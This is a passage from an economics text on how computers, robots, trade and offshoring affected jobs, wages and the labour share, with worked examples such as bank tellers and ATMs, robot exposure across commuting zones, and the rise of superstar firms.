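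A place's exposure to trade was almost unrelated to its exposure to computers. The population-weighted correlation between the two was −0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 from 2000 to 2007. Routine work was common both in cities with many offices, such as New York and Dallas, and in the factory towns around the Great Lakes. Chinese competition hit towns that made furniture, toys, clothes and shoes, many of them in southern states such as Tennessee and Mississippi.

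Trade and computers also affected jobs differently. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years reduced the share of working-age people with a job by about 0.7 percentage points. Zones with more routine work had no clear fall in total employment, although they lost routine jobs and gained others. Trade destroyed factory jobs at every level, including managers' jobs, while computers changed the mix of jobs within factories and offices. Computers affected factory work most in the 1980s, and their effect outside manufacturing grew over the next two decades. Trade had its largest effect in the 2000s.

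This is strong evidence that economists did not simply mistake Chinese competition for automation. The timing also rules out China as the main cause of rising wage inequality, because inequality grew fastest in the 1980s, when Chinese exports to the United States were still tiny. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured jobs rather than wages, so they did not estimate how much of the rise in inequality came from trade. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no direct effect of Chinese imports on relative pay, but they had already controlled for the growth and decline of each industry, and imports would do much of their damage to pay by shrinking industries.

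Offshoring is closer to automation because it also takes tasks away from workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the growth of imported parts and materials in each industry to estimate that offshoring explains 12% of the differences in wage growth. Firms in some industries automated and offshored at the same time, so the 12% does not simply add to the share that automation explains.

### Why the published shares differ

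Published estimates of technology's contribution range from up to a quarter to 70%. The table sets them beside the main estimates for other causes.

| Study | What it explains | Country and period | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaels and colleagues | Growth in demand for highly educated workers | 11 countries, 1980–2004 | ICT | Up to 25% |
| Autor, Katz and Krueger | Faster growth in demand for educated workers than before 1970 | US, since 1970 | Computers | 30–50% |
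| Autor, Levy and Murnane | Growth in demand for graduates | US, 1970–1998 (calculation covers 1980–1998) | Computers | 60% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Differences in wage growth between 500 groups | US, 1980–2016 | Robots, machinery and software | 50–70% |
| Autor, Manning and Smith | Growth in the gap between middle and low wages | US, 1980s | Lower real minimum wage | 30–40% |
| Mishel and Bivens | Median pay falling behind productivity | US, 1979–2017 | Unemployment, weaker bargaining, globalisation | 55% |

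Computers' share of the growth in demand for graduates can differ from their share of the rise in the college premium, because the premium also depends on the supply of graduates. Suppose demand for graduates grows by 3% a year relative to demand for other workers, computers cause half of that growth, and the relative number of graduates grows by 2% a year. Demand outpaces supply by one percentage point, so the premium rises. Without computers, demand would have grown by only 1.5% a year, and the premium would have fallen. Computers therefore explain 50% of the growth in demand but 150% of the rise in the premium. For the same reason, the shares of the causes that raised the premium can add up to more than 100%. Even if automation explains 80% of the rise, other causes can account for much more than 20%, because the growing number of graduates was pushing the premium down.

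The two studies also measured different technologies. Michaels and colleagues counted all ICT, including a laptop that makes a lawyer more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to estimate the effect of machines that replace people, so they counted industrial robots and dedicated machinery, which are not ICT. Their 50 to 70% therefore doesn't measure how computers affected wages. The lower figure from Michaels and colleagues also covers ten other countries, where wages were set differently than in the United States.

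Much of the dispute between Acemoglu and Restrepo and the Economic Policy Institute also comes from asking different questions. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups' pay grew more than others', while the Institute's Mishel and Bivens explain why the typical worker's pay grew so little. The automation estimate leaves much of the slow growth in overall pay unexplained. Total factor productivity rose by 35% between 1980 and 2016, about ten times the gain that the model attributes to automation. Average real wages rose by 29%, but about two-thirds of that came from a better-educated workforce, so wages for workers with a given level of education rose by only about 10%.

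## Whether automation reduced the number of jobs

Automation can reduce the number of workers employers need, as well as lower pay. American employment grew from about 99 million in 1980 to 146 million in 2007, the years in which computers reached most workplaces. These totals don't show whether automation reduced the number of jobs, because the population also grew and nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without automation. Economists have therefore studied particular occupations, places and industries, and have found job losses in some but not in others.

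### What happens after a machine takes over a task

Suppose an insurer buys software that does part of the work of settling a claim. It now needs fewer clerks for the same number of claims, which is displacement. But each claim also costs less to settle. If the insurer lowers its premiums, more people take out policies, and the remaining clerks have more claims to handle. People who would have bought insurance anyway save money, and when they spend it in restaurants, the restaurants hire more staff. The software may also create new tasks, such as investigating the claims it flags as suspicious.

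Economists use the term *new work* for tasks and job titles that did not exist in an earlier period. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the internet as an example. The internet made searching easy, which probably reduced the need for corporate librarians, but it also created jobs for web designers and for people who help websites rank higher in search results.

Automation displaces workers from tasks by definition, but its other effects depend on circumstances. For example, the insurer may keep the saving as profit, or its customers may already have all the insurance they want. In nineteenth-century America the offsetting effects were strong. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe how horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread through farming, then a third of the economy. Between about 1850 and 1870 the labour share in agriculture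 fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour across the economy still grew, because production moved to industry, where the labour share was already higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

### How much more customers buy

The *elasticity of demand* measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If it is 1.5, a 1% cut in price raises the quantity they buy by about 1.5%. Suppose a machine reduces the labour needed for each unit of a product by 30%, and the price also falls by 30%. With e as the elasticity of demand,

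employment after ÷ employment before = 0.7 × 0.7^(−e)

The first 0.7 is the labour needed per unit, and 0.7^(−e) is the factor by which sales grow. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 71% and employment rises by about 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 20% and employment falls by about 16%. Employment stays the same if the elasticity is 1.

The example makes automation look better for employment than it usually is, because prices rarely fall as much as labour per unit does. If wages make up 60% of the cost of a product, using 30% less labour reduces the cost by at most 18%. If the price also fell by 18%, employment would fall by about 6% with an elasticity of 1.5, and keeping it constant would require an elasticity of about 1.8. If the firm did not lower its price, employment would fall by 30%.

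Productivity in textiles, steel and cars grew quickly for many decades, and employment in all three industries rose for a long time before it fell. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) argues that this happened because demand was very elastic at first and became inelastic later. Someone who owns two shirts will buy several more if shirts become cheap, but someone with a full wardrobe won't. In the published version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen points out that these industries added workers for more decades than they lost them.

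Bessen's model fits the history of these three industries well, but it is harder to use for forecasting. An economist would have to know how close customers are to having enough of a product, which usually becomes clear only after lower prices stop increasing sales.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

The cash machine, or ATM, is the best-known case of a machine that did not destroy the job it seemed to threaten. American banks began installing ATMs in the 1970s and bought them much faster from the mid-1990s, until the country had more than 400,000. Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, found that the number of teller jobs did not fall as ATMs spread, even though the machines paid out cash and accepted deposits, which had been bank tellers' most common tasks.

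He gives two reasons. First, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Second, the tellers' remaining work became more valuable. They spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial products.

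Bessen's figures suggest that new branches made up for most of the loss of teller jobs in cities. When the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, banks would have needed 54% more branches to employ the same number. The number of branches rose by 43%, so teller employment in urban branches would have fallen by about 7%. Banks also had reasons to open branches besides the lower cost, since Congress removed most of the remaining limits on operating across state lines in 1994. The case shows that an occupation can survive the automation of its main task, but it is weaker evidence that the automation itself created jobs.

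The number of tellers later fell sharply. It had risen at American banks from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. The number of full-time tellers peaked at 342,000 in 2007, fell 52% to 163,000 in 2023, and recovered slightly to 183,000 in 2025, according to *Employed full time*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* uses a broader count and finds a smaller fall of nearly 30% since 2010, though advertisements for teller jobs fell by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of teller jobs to fall another 13% between 2025 and 2035.

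Part of the early decline probably came from the financial crisis and bank mergers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also links it to online and mobile banking. *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, an article by eSkill, which sells hiring tests, cites a Federal Reserve finding that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. The ATM had taken over one task inside the branch and made branches cheaper to run, whereas customers who pay in cheques by photographing them with a phone don't need a branch at all. Tellers' new tasks also depended on customers visiting branches, so online and mobile banking threatened those tasks as well as the old ones.

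### What robots did to employment

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble. They are a clear case of machines replacing people, although they are not ICT. A trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, also counts them by country and industry. For both reasons, they have become the most closely studied kind of automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure from its industries:

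exposure of a zone = Σ_i (share of the zone's workers in industry i) × (robots added per 1,000 workers in industry i)

Suppose 20% of a zone's workers make cars. If car makers add ten robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none, the zone's exposure is two robots per 1,000 workers. The two economists measured how quickly robots were spreading in each industry using adoption in European countries, because a slump or boom in Michigan could not have caused that adoption.

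Employment and wages fell in the more exposed zones relative to others. Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated the national effect, allowing for trade between zones. According to MIT Sloan, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the employment effect as 3.3 workers replaced by each robot. The two employment figures agree because, when about 60% of people have a job, 1,000 workers belong to a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is about 3.3.

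By 2020 robots had reduced American employment by about 400,000 jobs, or less than half a percent. The loss was serious in the places where it was concentrated, but robots were still too rare to have much effect on the national total.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others before 1990, and that other kinds of equipment and technology did not have the same effect. Both findings make it more likely that robots were the cause. But exposure was highest in towns that made cars, so anything else that hurt car makers after 1990 could also have affected the result.

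In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and did not find a similar loss. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or around 5% over the whole period, and lowered the prices of what the industries made. They found no statistically significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Because industries that expect to grow may buy more robots, they predicted each industry's adoption from the share of its 1980 hours spent on work that robots could later do. Their result does not rule out a modest loss, and it cannot show what happened to people who moved to industries outside the comparison.

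Germany has used many more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014 and found that robots had no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs in the areas most exposed to robots, but business services gained about as many. An earlier draft estimated the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 in total, almost a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many workers moved to a different occupation at the same plant. The losses came entirely from factories creating fewer jobs for young people, similar to the fall in entry to routine work in France.

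### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some measure employment at single firms and others measure it across whole industries. Firms that buy robots often hire more people, because they can undercut their rivals. *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* (Dizikes, 2020) describes research by Acemoglu and Restrepo on French industry between 2010 and 2015. Firms that were quick to adopt robots became more productive and hired more workers, but their competitors shrank and total employment fell. If a firm with 100 workers buys robots and grows to 110 while its rivals shrink from 300 workers to 280, a study of that firm alone would find a 10% gain in jobs, even though employment in the industry fell by 2.5%.

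A similar problem affects comparisons between places. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the American study, each robot reduced employment by about six workers in its commuting zone, but by 3.3 in the country as a whole. When robots in one zone make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere have more money to spend, which creates some jobs in other zones. The national figure therefore depends on a model of how the zones trade with one another.

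These differences in method do not explain why American zones lost employment overall and German ones did not. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that labour costs matter, because a firm saves more by automating when wages are high and workers are hard to find. Output then grows more, which creates more work in the tasks that machines can't do. Germany, Japan and South Korea adopted robots partly because their factory workers were ageing and too few young people were available to replace them. In the United States, a robot was more likely to replace someone an employer could have hired cheaply.

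The two economists call machines that barely outperform the people they replace "so-so technologies". Their examples include automated telephone lines, which replaced human agents without improving service. Dizikes adds supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work. Because such machines save so little, they can be worse for employment than machines that greatly outperform people.

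Labour scarcity is a plausible explanation for the difference between Germany and the United States, but two countries are not enough to test it. German employers also find it harder to dismiss people, which gives them a reason to retrain staff. And German factories export much of what they make, so lower prices can attract customers worldwide.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson found no clear fall in total employment in commuting zones with more routine work, so the evidence on computers looks more like the German results on robots than the American ones.

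### Counting the tasks lost and gained

Studies of robots or cash machines each cover one technology. To estimate the effect of all automation on American demand for labour, Acemoglu and Restrepo started with an identity:

total pay = value added × labour share

Automation raises value added and lowers the labour share, so total pay can rise or fall. In a simple model, production requires tasks numbered from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to I and people do the rest, so the labour share is N − I.

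If N is 1 and I is 0.4, people do 60% of the tasks and receive 60% of the income. If better machines raise I to 0.5, the labour share drops to 50%, and output would have to grow by 20% to keep total pay where it was. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, the tasks run from 0.1 to 1.1, because the oldest have become obsolete. Machines still do everything up to 0.5, but that is now 40% of the total, so people are back to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this effect of new tasks *reinstatement*.

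Nobody records N or I, so the two economists inferred changes in them from each industry's labour share. The labour share can also change simply because wages and the cost of equipment change, and they subtracted an estimate of that effect:

change due to tasks = % change in labour share − (1 − σ) × (1 − labour share) × (w − r − g)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which they set at 0.8. The growth rates of wages and of the cost of capital are w and r, and g is how much faster labour's productivity grew than capital's, which they assumed to be 1.46% a year after 1987. In an industry with a labour share of 60% where wages grew 3.5% a year faster than the cost of capital, the adjustment is 0.2 × 0.4 × 2.04%, so the labour share should have risen by about 0.16%. If the labour share fell by 1% instead, machines must have taken over tasks worth about 1.16% of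 it.

They counted the five-year average of this figure as displacement when it was negative and as reinstatement when it was positive. The table gives their results for the private sector, in percent a year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per head of population | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Contribution of growth in output per head | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
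| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades after the Second World War, machines took over many tasks from workers (displacement), but new tasks for workers appeared almost as fast (reinstatement). After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, and the gap between them reduced total pay by about 10% over 30 years. Slower growth in output held total pay down more than this gap did, and total pay per head has hardly grown since 2000. In manufacturing alone, displacement came to about 30%.

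Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) repeated the exercise for 44 industries in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, and the article's online appendix gives the averages. Displacement was 17% and reinstatement 19.6% between 1947 and 1987, while from 1987 to 2016 displacement was 16% and reinstatement only 10%. These figures are percentage changes in industries' labour shares, not shares of jobs as Dizikes describes them. An industry that had a labour share of 60% in 1987, and then average displacement and reinstatement, would have ended at about 56%. Displacement was also faster in the later period, because the 16% occurred over 29 years and the earlier 17% over 40.

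### What the accounting assumes

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that over any five years an industry either automates or adds new tasks, but not both. If an industry loses 3% of its labour share to machines and gains 2% from new tasks, their method records displacement of 1% and no reinstatement. They acknowledge that their estimates of displacement and reinstatement would then both be too low. The net effect is more reliable than either estimate alone.

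The method also assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because profit margins rise or employers become better able to hold down pay, the method wrongly counts the fall as automation. Many economists think at least one of these changes happened after the 1980s. The method also counts offshoring as displacement.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their figures for 1987 to 2017 against more direct evidence. The change in tasks was less favourable to workers in industries with more robots, more routine jobs in 1990 or more factories using automated equipment. It was more favourable in industries that employed many people in occupations with new job titles. These links remained after accounting for Chinese imports and offshoring. The estimates therefore seem to partly reflect automation and new tasks, but we can't tell from these links how much of the 16% or the 10% has another cause.

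The two economists measured total pay, which can fall because fewer people work or because each person earns less. Even a perfect measure of displacement and reinstatement based on total pay could not separate these causes, so it would not show how many jobs were lost or gained. American employment grew for most of the period, so the shift in tasks probably did more to hold back wages than to put people out of work.

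They also found that industries with more reinstatement (new tasks for workers) shifted their spending on pay towards less educated workers before 1987 and towards graduates afterwards. The later result is less certain. An additional 10% of reinstatement was associated with a rise of about 7% in relative demand for graduates, but after accounting for displacement in the same industries, the estimate falls to about 5% and is no longer statistically significant.

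Acemoglu and Restrepo think the balance changed because employers and inventors had stronger reasons to automate. The American tax system subsidises equipment and taxes employment, large technology companies prefer to work with few staff, and the government supports less of the long-term research that might lead to new tasks. They present these as possible explanations, and the accounts do not test them.

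### Who gets new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred new tasks from the labour share, so other economists have tried to observe new work directly. Americans describe their jobs in their own words on census forms, and the Census Bureau keeps an index of these job titles that it revises every decade. For *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions of the index and counted a title as new when it first appeared.

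"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" concludes that most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Using patents, it also finds that new job titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions made workers' output more useful, and more slowly where inventions automated their tasks. Automation reduced demand for labour more after 1980 than before, but the inventions that made workers' output more useful did not increase demand more than before. These findings point in the same direction as Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounts and rest on largely separate evidence.

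The index lists job titles but not the people who hold them. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses people's own written answers in the 1940 and 1950 censuses and in the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey, from 2011 to 2023. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, 18% of American workers in the later period had kinds of jobs introduced since 1970.

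The 18% does not mean the economy has 18% more jobs than it would have had otherwise, because many of these people would have found older kinds of work. Some new titles may also be new names for old tasks. On the other hand, the figure leaves out a secretary whose work has changed completely but whose title hasn't. Acemoglu and Restrepo quote a broader figure, that about half of employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. But that counts everyone who joined such an occupation, even those who did the same work as before.

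New work pays more than existing work does for similar people, which suggests that it isn't just existing work under a new name. The premium is highest for the newest jobs and shrinks as they age. Autor and colleagues attribute this to scarcity, since few people know how to do a job when it first appears and employers have to pay extra until others learn. The premium for new work linked to technology lasts longer and is four times as large as the premium for new work that comes from changes in taste, income or population, such as "mental health aide" (new in 1970) or "conference planner" (new in 1990). Some of the premium may reflect the ability of the people who take new jobs rather than the jobs themselves.

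People under 30 are the most likely to do new work, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. Between 2011 and 2023, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than high-school graduates. In 1950 much of the new work was in factories and offices and open to people without a degree, but now it is mostly professional and managerial. The new jobs that people without a degree get now tend to be in health and personal services, and are less specialised and lower paid than the earlier factory and office jobs.

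New work therefore did little for many of the people who had lost tasks. Kogan and colleagues found that new technology reduced the earnings of workers over 35, who are less likely than younger workers to move into new kinds of job. Even if new jobs replace all those lost in the economy, some older workers may never get one.

Government spending can also create new work. During the Second World War, the American government paid for large factories in some counties but not in other, similar ones. In 1940, new work was equally common in both groups. By 1950, its share of employment was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories, and the difference was about twice as large within manufacturing. People who had lived in those counties in 1940 were more likely to have new work ten years later, so newcomers did not take all of it.

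## Who received the profits from information technology

New work can keep people employed even as the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages, falls. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) reports that the American labour share in 2022 was at its lowest since the Great Depression. It had fallen by about 7 percentage points since the Second World War, and the world's labour share had fallen by about 6 points since 1980. In a later opinion article, Neiman puts the American figure at about 53%, the lowest on record.

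Technology can shift income from wages to profits in three ways. Cheaper equipment can replace labour. Software can favour large firms, because a $10 million booking system costs 1% of sales for a hotel chain with $1 billion in sales but 20% for a rival with $50 million. Automation can also raise the return on existing wealth.

### Cheaper equipment

For *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013), Karabarbounis and Neiman assembled company-sector accounts for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. The labour share of company income worldwide fell from about 64% to 59%, and it trended downward in 42 of the 59 countries. More than 90% of the fall took place within industries, so little of it came from a shift from manufacturing to finance.

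Over the same period, the price of investment goods, such as machinery and software, fell by about 25% relative to consumer goods. Countries where it fell furthest also tended to have the largest falls in the labour share. Whether cheaper equipment should have this effect depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If profit margins stay at zero and nothing else changes,

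capital share after ÷ capital share before = (cost of capital after ÷ cost of capital before)^(1−σ)

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1, firms respond to cheaper equipment by using just enough more of it to keep its share of income constant. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at 1.25. At that value, a 25% fall in the cost of capital raises the capital share from 36% to about 38.7% and lowers the labour share from 64% to 61.3%, roughly half of the fall they observed. If σ were 0.8, the same fall in the cost of capital would raise the labour share to 66%.

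The result is controversial because most earlier estimates of σ were below 1. Those estimates usually came from changes in wages and equipment costs within one country over time, while Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long trends across countries. Their estimate hardly changed when they allowed for rising profit margins. But a country where equipment became much cheaper may also have deregulated its markets in the same years, and a comparison of 59 countries can't rule out every such coincidence.

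The estimate also covers all investment goods, not only computers. Eden and Gaggl separated ICT from other capital. ICT is a small part of the capital stock, but it replaces labour easily and its cost fell sharply. They attribute more than a quarter of the global decline in labour's share of income to automation through ICT, a result that can hold even if σ for capital as a whole is well below 1.

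The timing in the United States fits this explanation poorly. According to Karabarbounis's figures, the labour share of US companies had almost no trend between 1971 and 1995, then fell by 3.3 percentage points a decade. The price of computing fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, before that decline began. Companies may have been slow to reorganise around computers, or something else may have lowered the labour share.

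### How the labour share can fall when no firm's does

Suppose an industry has two firms. One adds $60 million of value and pays 80% of it to its workers. The other is more automated, adds $40 million and pays its workers 40%. Together they pay workers $64 million of the $100 million they add, a labour share of 64%.

Cheaper computers then help the automated firm undercut its rival. Its value added rises to $60 million, and the rival's falls to $50 million. Each firm still pays its workers the same share of its value added as before, but together they now pay $64 million out of $110 million, or 58%. Total pay has not changed, so the owners have received all of the growth.

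Karabarbounis gives a more extreme example, in which one firm uses only labour and the other only capital. Neither firm can substitute capital for labour, yet the industry behaves as if σ were above 1 because customers switch between the two firms. Low estimates of σ for individual firms therefore do not refute the estimate of 1.25, which *Trends in Factor Shares* applies to whole industries and countries.

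Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, tested whether this had happened in the United States. They used census records of companies in six sectors that provide about 80% of employment, mostly from 1982 to 2012, and split the labour share into two parts:

labour share = average of firms' shares + Σ_i (weight of firm i − average weight) × (share of firm i − average share)

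A firm's weight is its share of the sector's value added. In the two-firm example, the average stays at 60%, while the second part falls from +4 to −1.8 points. Economists call a change in the second part reallocation. The table shows the results for manufacturing, where payroll's share of value added fell by 16.1 percentage points.

| Source of the change, 1982–2012 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
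| Change at the average surviving firm | −2.9 |
| Reallocation among surviving firms | −13.2 |
| Firms that closed | −5.1 |
| New firms | +5.2 |

Some of this reallocation took place between industries rather than between competitors. When Autor and colleagues separated the two, reallocation among surviving firms in the same industry explained 7.9 of the 16.1 points, or about half of the fall, compared with four-fifths in the main calculation.

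The economists lacked usable figures for value added in the other five sectors, so they measured payroll as a share of sales. Reallocation lowered this ratio in all five, but the ratio at the average surviving firm rose. On net, the ratio fell slightly in retail, barely changed in wholesale and rose in services and finance. National accounts show a clearer decline in labor's share outside manufacturing, so the crude measure may partly explain these mixed results. Even so, the evidence for the "superstar" explanation is much stronger for manufacturing than for the rest of the economy.

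Labour shares also fell most in industries where a few firms gained a larger share of sales. In manufacturing, an additional 10-point rise in the top four firms' share over five years went with an additional fall of about 1.5 points in the payroll share. But the top four's share rose by only about one point every five years on average, which would account for roughly 0.15 points of the average five-year fall of 2.2 points. Concentration is a poor measure of how much business moved to firms with low labour shares, because such firms can gain business without making the top four much larger.

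### Whether computers helped large firms grow

In Autor and colleagues' model, tougher competition moves customers to the most productive firms. They note that cheaper information technology could have the same effect, but they did not measure firms' technology.

In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019) studied records of French firms' spending on hardware and software. Larger firms used more of both relative to their labour and other capital, and this pattern held from firms with a handful of workers to those with tens of thousands. The economists argue that firms become harder to coordinate as they grow and that computers help with this. Large firms therefore gain most when computers get cheaper, and can lower their prices and take customers from small ones.

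In France, business moved towards firms with low labour shares between 1990 and 2007, which on its own would have reduced the overall labour share by about 4 percentage points. But labour shares within firms rose by about as much, so the overall share hardly changed. Lashkari and colleagues explain this by arguing that computers complement other inputs, including labour. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs at 0.39, which implies that when computers get cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their budget on them and a larger share on everything else. Their model attributes about 2 points of each movement to cheaper information technology, and the final version of the paper (2024) also puts the contribution at around half. Computers can therefore help large firms grow without reducing workers' overall share.

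The evidence from American firms is less favourable to workers. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) followed about 5,000 firms. Investment in information technology clearly raised sales, but its effect on employment was small and disappeared in the stricter tests. A 1% increase in how intensively a firm used the technology was associated with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in its labour share.

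Their explanation is that software lets a firm copy its best way of working from one branch to the next. The pharmacy chain CVS did this across thousands of shops. Walmart used computers to manage its supply chain, and its market share rose from 9% in 1987 to 30% around 2000.

In American data from 1976 to 1989, however, investment in information technology was followed by smaller firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that early systems mainly made it easier to buy from outside suppliers, while later ones, such as company-wide planning software, made it easier to run a large organisation.

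Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, estimates that proprietary systems, on which American firms spend about $250 billion a year, account for most of the growth in industry concentration. An earlier version of the paper (2017) found that the use of these systems was also associated with higher profit margins at the top four firms compared with the rest. A rival can buy the same spreadsheet program as Walmart, but not Walmart's own logistics system, which would explain why the advantage lasts.

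Corporate concentration was rising long before computers, however. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest American companies' share of sales and assets had risen persistently for a century. Before the 1970s it rose most in manufacturing and mining, yet the national labour share fell by only about 0.2 percentage points a decade between 1946 and 1970. The growth of large firms does not necessarily lower the labour share, so a full explanation must also account for why large firms came to pay workers a smaller share of company income.

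### What investors were paying for

Share prices give another measure of what computers were worth to owners. Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, studied more than 1,000 American firms over eight years and found that each additional dollar of computers was associated with up to ten dollars of additional market value. Other kinds of capital had no such premium.

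Spending one dollar on computers cannot by itself make a firm's shareholders nine dollars richer, because every firm would then keep buying computers until the gain disappeared. Brynjolfsson and Yang concluded that firms with many computers also owned other valuable assets that did not appear in their accounts. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, linked the additional value to organisational capital, such as new ways of working that a firm develops alongside its computers.

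Cabot Bank's training of its clerks was an investment of this kind. If a company spends nine dollars on training, software and reorganisation for every dollar it spends on hardware, its market value should rise by about ten dollars per dollar of hardware, even if the whole project earns only a normal return. Tambe and colleagues (2021) likewise argue that a firm's market value should reflect the income expected from its digital capital, just as it reflects the income expected from a factory.

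On this reading, part of what looks like exceptional profit from computers is the return on earlier spending that accountants did not count as investment. The size of that part is uncertain, because well-managed firms and firms with little competition may be worth more for other reasons and also buy more computers. If so, the ten-to-one ratio exaggerates how much organisational capital there was. The ratio is still consistent with *Beyond Computation*, which suggested that official figures miss most of this capital.

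### Owners and employees

A higher return on capital mostly benefits people who already own a lot of it. If the return rises from 5% to 6%, a household with $1 million in shares gains $10,000 a year and one with $20,000 gains $200. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo included this effect in a 2022 model of automation. In their model, automation increases the demand for capital, and the return on wealth stays higher if people do not save enough to meet that demand. Top incomes then grow, while wages can stagnate.

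One objection is that interest rates fell around the world for about forty years. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo reply that the relevant return is on productive capital, such as company shares, not on safe assets, such as government bonds. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes their claim harder to test, because the return on a business also includes compensation for risk and any profit from market power.

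Owners and workers also overlap. Many employees receive dividends or interest, and some are paid partly in shares. In the American national accounts, bonuses and most exercised stock options count as pay. A manager's gain from a rising share price can therefore raise the measured labour share, so the decline in that share may understate how far ordinary workers' pay fell behind.

There is less evidence on which employees shared in company profits. In Norway, only graduates' pay rose when broadband arrived. Autor and colleagues point out that firms such as Google and Facebook have very large market values but relatively small, highly skilled workforces. Both examples suggest that graduates were better placed to share in the gains, but neither shows how a typical firm divided its profits among its staff.

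### Housing, accounting and market power

Rising housing costs explain some of the long-run decline in the labour share. National accounts count rent as income from capital, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Leaving out housing reduces Karabarbounis's estimate of the American decline since 1946 from 6.5 to 4.5 percentage points. But since 1996 the labour share has fallen about as fast without housing (2.0 points a decade) as with it (1.8 points), so housing does not explain the decline since then.

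Depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of equipment, is a stronger objection when the question is who became richer. Suppose a company adds $10 million of value, pays its staff $6.5 million and loses $1 million to depreciation. New computers raise its value added by $0.5 million a year, but also cost $0.5 million more a year to replace. The labour share falls from 65% to 62%, although the owners have no more to spend. Software and computers wear out or become obsolete faster than most other capital, so rising depreciation accounts for some of the measured decline. Karabarbounis still prefers to include depreciation in value added, because statisticians have to estimate it and replacing equipment uses real resources.

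A change in accounting also lowered the measured labour share. According to Neiman, American statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013. Counting software this way adds its value to output but leaves programmers' pay unchanged, so labour's share falls. Autor and colleagues cite work by Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, who argue that the labour share would have fallen little under the old treatment. But that treatment ignored the income that software brings its owners in later years. The change also cannot explain why factories' payroll fell relative to their sales, since sales do not depend on how accountants classify software.

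Market power is the hardest rival explanation to separate from technology. A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, and a higher markup leaves less of each sale for wages. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated that average markups at listed American companies rose from roughly 20% to 60% over about forty years. If the split of costs between labour and capital had stayed the same, this rise would have cut the labour share from 64% to 48%, far more than it actually fell. Karabarbounis thinks markups rose, but by less.

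In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, the average household ends up much better off if cheaper equipment caused the labour share to fall, and slightly worse off if higher markups did. Two findings count against the idea that weak competition policy raised American markups. Concentration and labour shares followed similar trends in Europe, where regulators acted more aggressively against large firms. The American industries that became more concentrated also tended to have faster productivity growth, which would be surprising if their leading firms had simply stopped competing. Autor and colleagues do not regard this evidence as conclusive, and think weak competition may matter in some industries, such as health care.

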